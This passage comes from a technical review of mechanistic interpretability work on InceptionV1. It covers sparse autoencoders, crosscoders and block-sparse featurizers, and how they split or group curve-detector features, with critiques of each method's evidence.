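Superposition would explain such units. Suppose a layer has two units but must signal three patterns.

| Pattern in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| A and B together | 10 | 10 |

Unit 1 responds to A and C, and unit 2 to B and C, so both look polysemantic to someone cataloging the units, and no unit responds only to C. The layer can still signal all three patterns if A and B rarely appear together, because the two together activate the units the way a strong C does.

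Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two units can each carry a different mixture of the same two unrelated features. Each unit then responds to both features, even though the layer has enough units to give each feature its own.

A sparse autoencoder searches for the hidden directions. It approximates a layer's activity $x$ at one image position as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + c_i)$$

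Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to minimize the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\lVert d_i\rVert$. The method resembles Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, but it describes a layer's activity instead of image patches. It also computes the feature activities in one step instead of searching for them.

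In the example, describing pattern C with its own feature has a penalty of 10, while describing it as a mixture of A and B has a penalty of 14.2. The penalty therefore favors giving C a feature. But when A and B do appear together, describing them as a strong C has a penalty of 14.1, while describing them as A and B has a penalty of 20, so the autoencoder tends to activate C's feature even though C is absent.

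### New features in the first five layers

In June 2024, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that the catalog covers. The autoencoders had twice as many features as inputs in conv2d0 and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton sampled activity from ten positions in each ImageNet image, choosing strongly active positions more often because most positions show background and produce weak activity. Before training, Gorton had to correct a software copy of InceptionV1 because small differences in its normalization step significantly changed the network's behavior.

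Some of the new features explain units that the catalog could not. Olah's team had left unit 44 in conv2d1 uncategorized. The autoencoder divides the unit's activity among brightness gradients of several orientations, color contrast and complex Gabor patterns. In mixed3b, unit 376 responds to boundaries, most strongly when one side is fur. The autoencoder seems to split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

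Gorton examined the curve family using drawn curves, as Cammarata's team had. Several features closely matched the known curve units, and others peaked at orientations that no unit preferred. The "double curve" unit 359 split into three main features, one for each of its two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty grew, the double feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger.

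This supports the idea that unit 359 mixes two curve features. It also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents all these results as examples and believes they reflect a general trend, but does not try to show this systematically. The paper therefore does not count how many units are mixtures or how many features are interpretable.

Features that fill the gaps between curve units are also weaker evidence for hidden detectors than they seem. Suppose two neighboring curve units prefer orientations of 0° and 50°. A curve at 25° excites both moderately, and a direction that weights them equally can peak there. An autoencoder could therefore place a feature between any two units with overlapping tuning, whether or not the network has a dedicated detector for that angle.

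### Features spread across branches

Gorton had trained the mixed3a autoencoder on only the 3×3 branch and the mixed3b autoencoder on only the 5×5 branch, assuming that a feature would stay in the branch whose filter size suited it best. A later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b showed that this was only partly right. The feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had about 80% of its positive weight there, although the branch contains only a fifth of the layer's units. Many features seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, which agrees with what Voss's team had found for curve units. The earlier autoencoders remain valid, but they must have missed features that cross branches.

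*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search to mixed4a through mixed4e. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, here 32, and sets the rest to zero instead of using a sparsity penalty. The 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c contributed heavily to features for animals in a certain pose or part of the image, while color features in mixed4d relied more on a 1×1 branch. This study also gives examples rather than a full taxonomy.

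### Sorting features by how they rotate

The units in the catalog were grouped by eye. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, October 2024) automated part of this grouping. A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes mixed3b's activity for one image and is trained to reconstruct the activity for 32 versions of that image: 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and a mirror image of each. It uses the activity at the same point in the scene for every version.

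Each feature is therefore a list of 32 blocks, one for each version, and each block has a number for every unit. Turning a curve by 90 degrees moves the blocks of its feature four places along. To compare two features $v_i$ and $v_j$, Gorton tried every such reordering $g$ and kept the best match:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\,\cos\big(v_i,\; g(v_j)\big)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Two curve features with different orientations can score close to 1, even though their directions in the layer's ordinary activity are quite different.

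Gorton then drew a map of the features with UMAP, a program that places similar items near each other. The clusters largely matched the hand-made families. In a cluster of divots and corners, the features ranged gradually from angular to rounded. The map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder showed structure within families such as the curves, but the borders between families were less distinct.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the crosscoder. Its similarity score ignores rotation, while the ordinary autoencoder's was a plain cosine, so some of the cleaner grouping comes from the score itself. UMAP can also exaggerate the gaps between groups. The result is still useful evidence for families whose members differ by rotation, because the method had no access to the catalog's labels. It provides less evidence about families whose members differ in hue or size, which Gorton suggests studying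 with hue rotation or scaling in place of rotation.

The blocks also show a feature's symmetry. A line feature's blocks match at 0 and 180 degrees, while a curve feature's blocks match only after 360 degrees. Cammarata's team needed tuning curves to establish this kind of fact, but here a researcher can read it directly from the feature.

### Why an autoencoder cuts a circle into pieces

Orientation has no natural gaps, so a layer might represent it as a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Four features that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point on the circle. But a point halfway between two of them needs an activity of 0.71 from each, a total of 1.41, whereas a feature aimed straight at it would need only 1. With $n$ evenly spaced features and perfect reconstruction, the highest total is

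$$\frac{1}{\cos(180^\circ/n)}$$

which is 1.41 for 4 features, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Each new feature lowers the penalty a little, although the circle has not changed.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this in practice in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A feature manifold is a feature whose possible values form a smooth shape, such as a curve or surface. Autoencoders trained on points from a circle kept dividing it into shorter arcs, which researchers call tiling, and dozens of features could reduce the loss before it levelled off. In a real network, an autoencoder may use its features to tile a common manifold and never learn rarer ones.

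The result changed when the points also varied in their distance from the center, as they would if the feature could be weak or strong. The autoencoders then used only about two features per dimension, probably because of the thresholds. An autoencoder feature that fires when its input exceeds 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction on a circle of radius 1, but 63 degrees on a circle of radius 2, so it cannot represent a fixed range of angles.

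Michaud and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of the features had a neighbor that pointed in nearly the same direction, as tiling would produce. But duplicate features would produce the same pattern, and the sparsity penalty hardly discourages them, since two copies at half strength incur the same total penalty as one at full strength.

### One block for all the curves

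In June 2026, Fel and colleagues introduced block-sparse featurizers, which charge for groups of directions instead of single ones. They sort the directions into blocks $D_g$ and aim to minimize

$$\frac12\Big\lVert x-\sum_g z_g D_g\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\cdot(\text{number of blocks with } z_g\neq 0)$$

Each $z_g$ is a short list of numbers, which may be positive or negative. Once a block is active, its numbers can take any values without further penalty. The magnitude of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows which version of the feature it is. One two-dimensional block can represent a whole circle, so splitting the circle into arcs no longer reduces the penalty.

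The team first tested the method on artificial sums of known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. Individual blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder. These data fit the method's assumptions by construction, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for InceptionV1.

On InceptionV1, a single 16-dimensional block stayed active for drawn curves of every orientation. Its output traces a closed loop as the curve turns through 360 degrees. Fel and colleagues split this loop into Fourier modes, where mode $k$ repeats $k$ times per turn. In the simplest case, each mode is a circle $(\cos k\theta, \sin k\theta)$ in its own plane.

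| Orientation of the curve | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | (1, 0) |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Mode 1 maps each orientation to a different point. Mode 2 maps a curve and the same curve turned by 180 degrees to the same point, and mode 3 repeats every 120 degrees. In the curve block, these modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

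The higher modes make similar orientations easier to tell apart. If each mode is a perfect circle, the overlap between the block's outputs for two curves that differ by an angle $\delta$ is

$$\frac{59\cos\delta + 18\cos 2\delta + 12\cos 3\delta}{89}$$

At 60 degrees, this is 0.10, compared with 0.50 for mode 1 alone. A later unit that takes input from the block can therefore respond to a narrower range of orientations.

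Fourier modes can describe any response that depends on an angle, including noise, so finding some variance in modes 2 and 3 proves little. The team built a null baseline to check how much variance would appear there by chance. They kept mode 1 of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of the same total energy, and passed the result through the same block.

| Response | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
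|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response before the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Output of the curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Baseline with mode 1 only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline with mode 1 and noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The higher modes are hundreds of times stronger than in the noise baseline, and even stronger before the block, so they must come from InceptionV1 and not from the featurizer.

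But the baseline doesn't rule out that the higher modes come from a family of separate units. A bell-shaped tuning curve narrower than a cosine contains higher modes, so ten units with such curves at different orientations would produce them too. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the modes as symmetries that the network has learned, a stronger claim than the baseline supports. They also suggest that the curve units whose responses repeat every 180 degrees are reading mode 2. Comparing the directions of those units with the plane of mode 2 would test this.

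### Three readings of a family

A family could be a set of units, a set of directions, or one continuous feature.

The best argument for analyzing the network by single units is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so applying it to rotated mixtures of units would change what the layer computes. The curve units also respond to little besides curves, and copies with hand-set weights reproduce much of their tuning. Such selective units would be unlikely if the network stored curves in arbitrary mixtures. This argument is much weaker for the many units in mixed3b that Olah's team could not describe.

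Those units are the best evidence for treating directions as features. Splitting unit 44 gives meaning to a unit that had none in the catalog, and vision transformers contain curve features that are directions rather than single units. But the number of features, and sometimes their meaning, changes with the autoencoder's penalty and size.

Treating the curves as one continuous feature would explain why the number of detectors changes with the method. If orientation is a loop, the ten units and the larger set of autoencoder features both divide up the same loop, and neither number is the correct count. Such features may be common. In the vision transformer DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use 16. However, a 16-dimensional block could hold either a loop or ten separate curve directions, so finding the whole family in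 one block does not show which is there. Some families also have no obvious property that varies smoothly, and the crude head detectors in mixed3b may be one of them.

The readings are not fully exclusive. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah writes that any multidimensional feature can probably also be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. He proposes two considerations for choosing between the descriptions. The first is continuity, which favors a single multidimensional feature, for example if a language model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. The second is whether some directions within the feature are natural landmarks or all are equally good.

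### What would tell them apart

Smooth changes in activity as a curve turns cannot show whether the network represents curves as distinct directions or as a continuous loop, because separate units with overlapping tuning curves also produce such changes. A more informative test would be to train several autoencoders on the same mixed3b activity from different random starts and compare the orientations that their curve features prefer. If the network has distinct curve directions, the same orientations should return each time. If it has a continuous loop with no preferred orientations, each autoencoder should divide the loop at arbitrary points, so the orientations should shift from run to run while the loop stays the same. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this kind of arbitrary division could explain why autoencoders often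 learn different features in different runs.

They also looked at how features fire together to find groups that belong to one manifold. Features that each cover a different slice of the manifold rarely fire together, while features that jointly span the whole shape fire at the same time. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found a mixture, with many partly redundant features for each manifold. The method can find a family without labels, but it is less useful for choosing between the readings, since separate curve detectors with very different orientations would also rarely fire together. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has shown that real activity meets the strict mathematical definition of one.

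Interventions can show whether later layers use the loop. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, moved a language model's internal activity along a circle, and its output changed predictably. The equivalent for InceptionV1 would be to take a photograph that contains a curve, shift the curve block's output 36 degrees along the loop, and leave the rest of mixed3b unchanged. If units in mixed4a then respond as they would to a rotated curve, they get orientation from the block; otherwise, they rely on something outside it. Fel and colleagues steered an image generator by moving within blocks, but for InceptionV1's curves they only measured responses.

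Another test could use the existing weights, with no new training. Each mixed4a unit has weights from the ten curve units. Researchers could hide one curve unit's weights and predict them from the other nine, using only the units' preferred orientations. Accurate predictions across many mixed4a units would mean that the next layer uses each curve unit as little more than a sample of one continuous property, orientation. Large errors would mean that individual curve units have connections that orientation does not explain.
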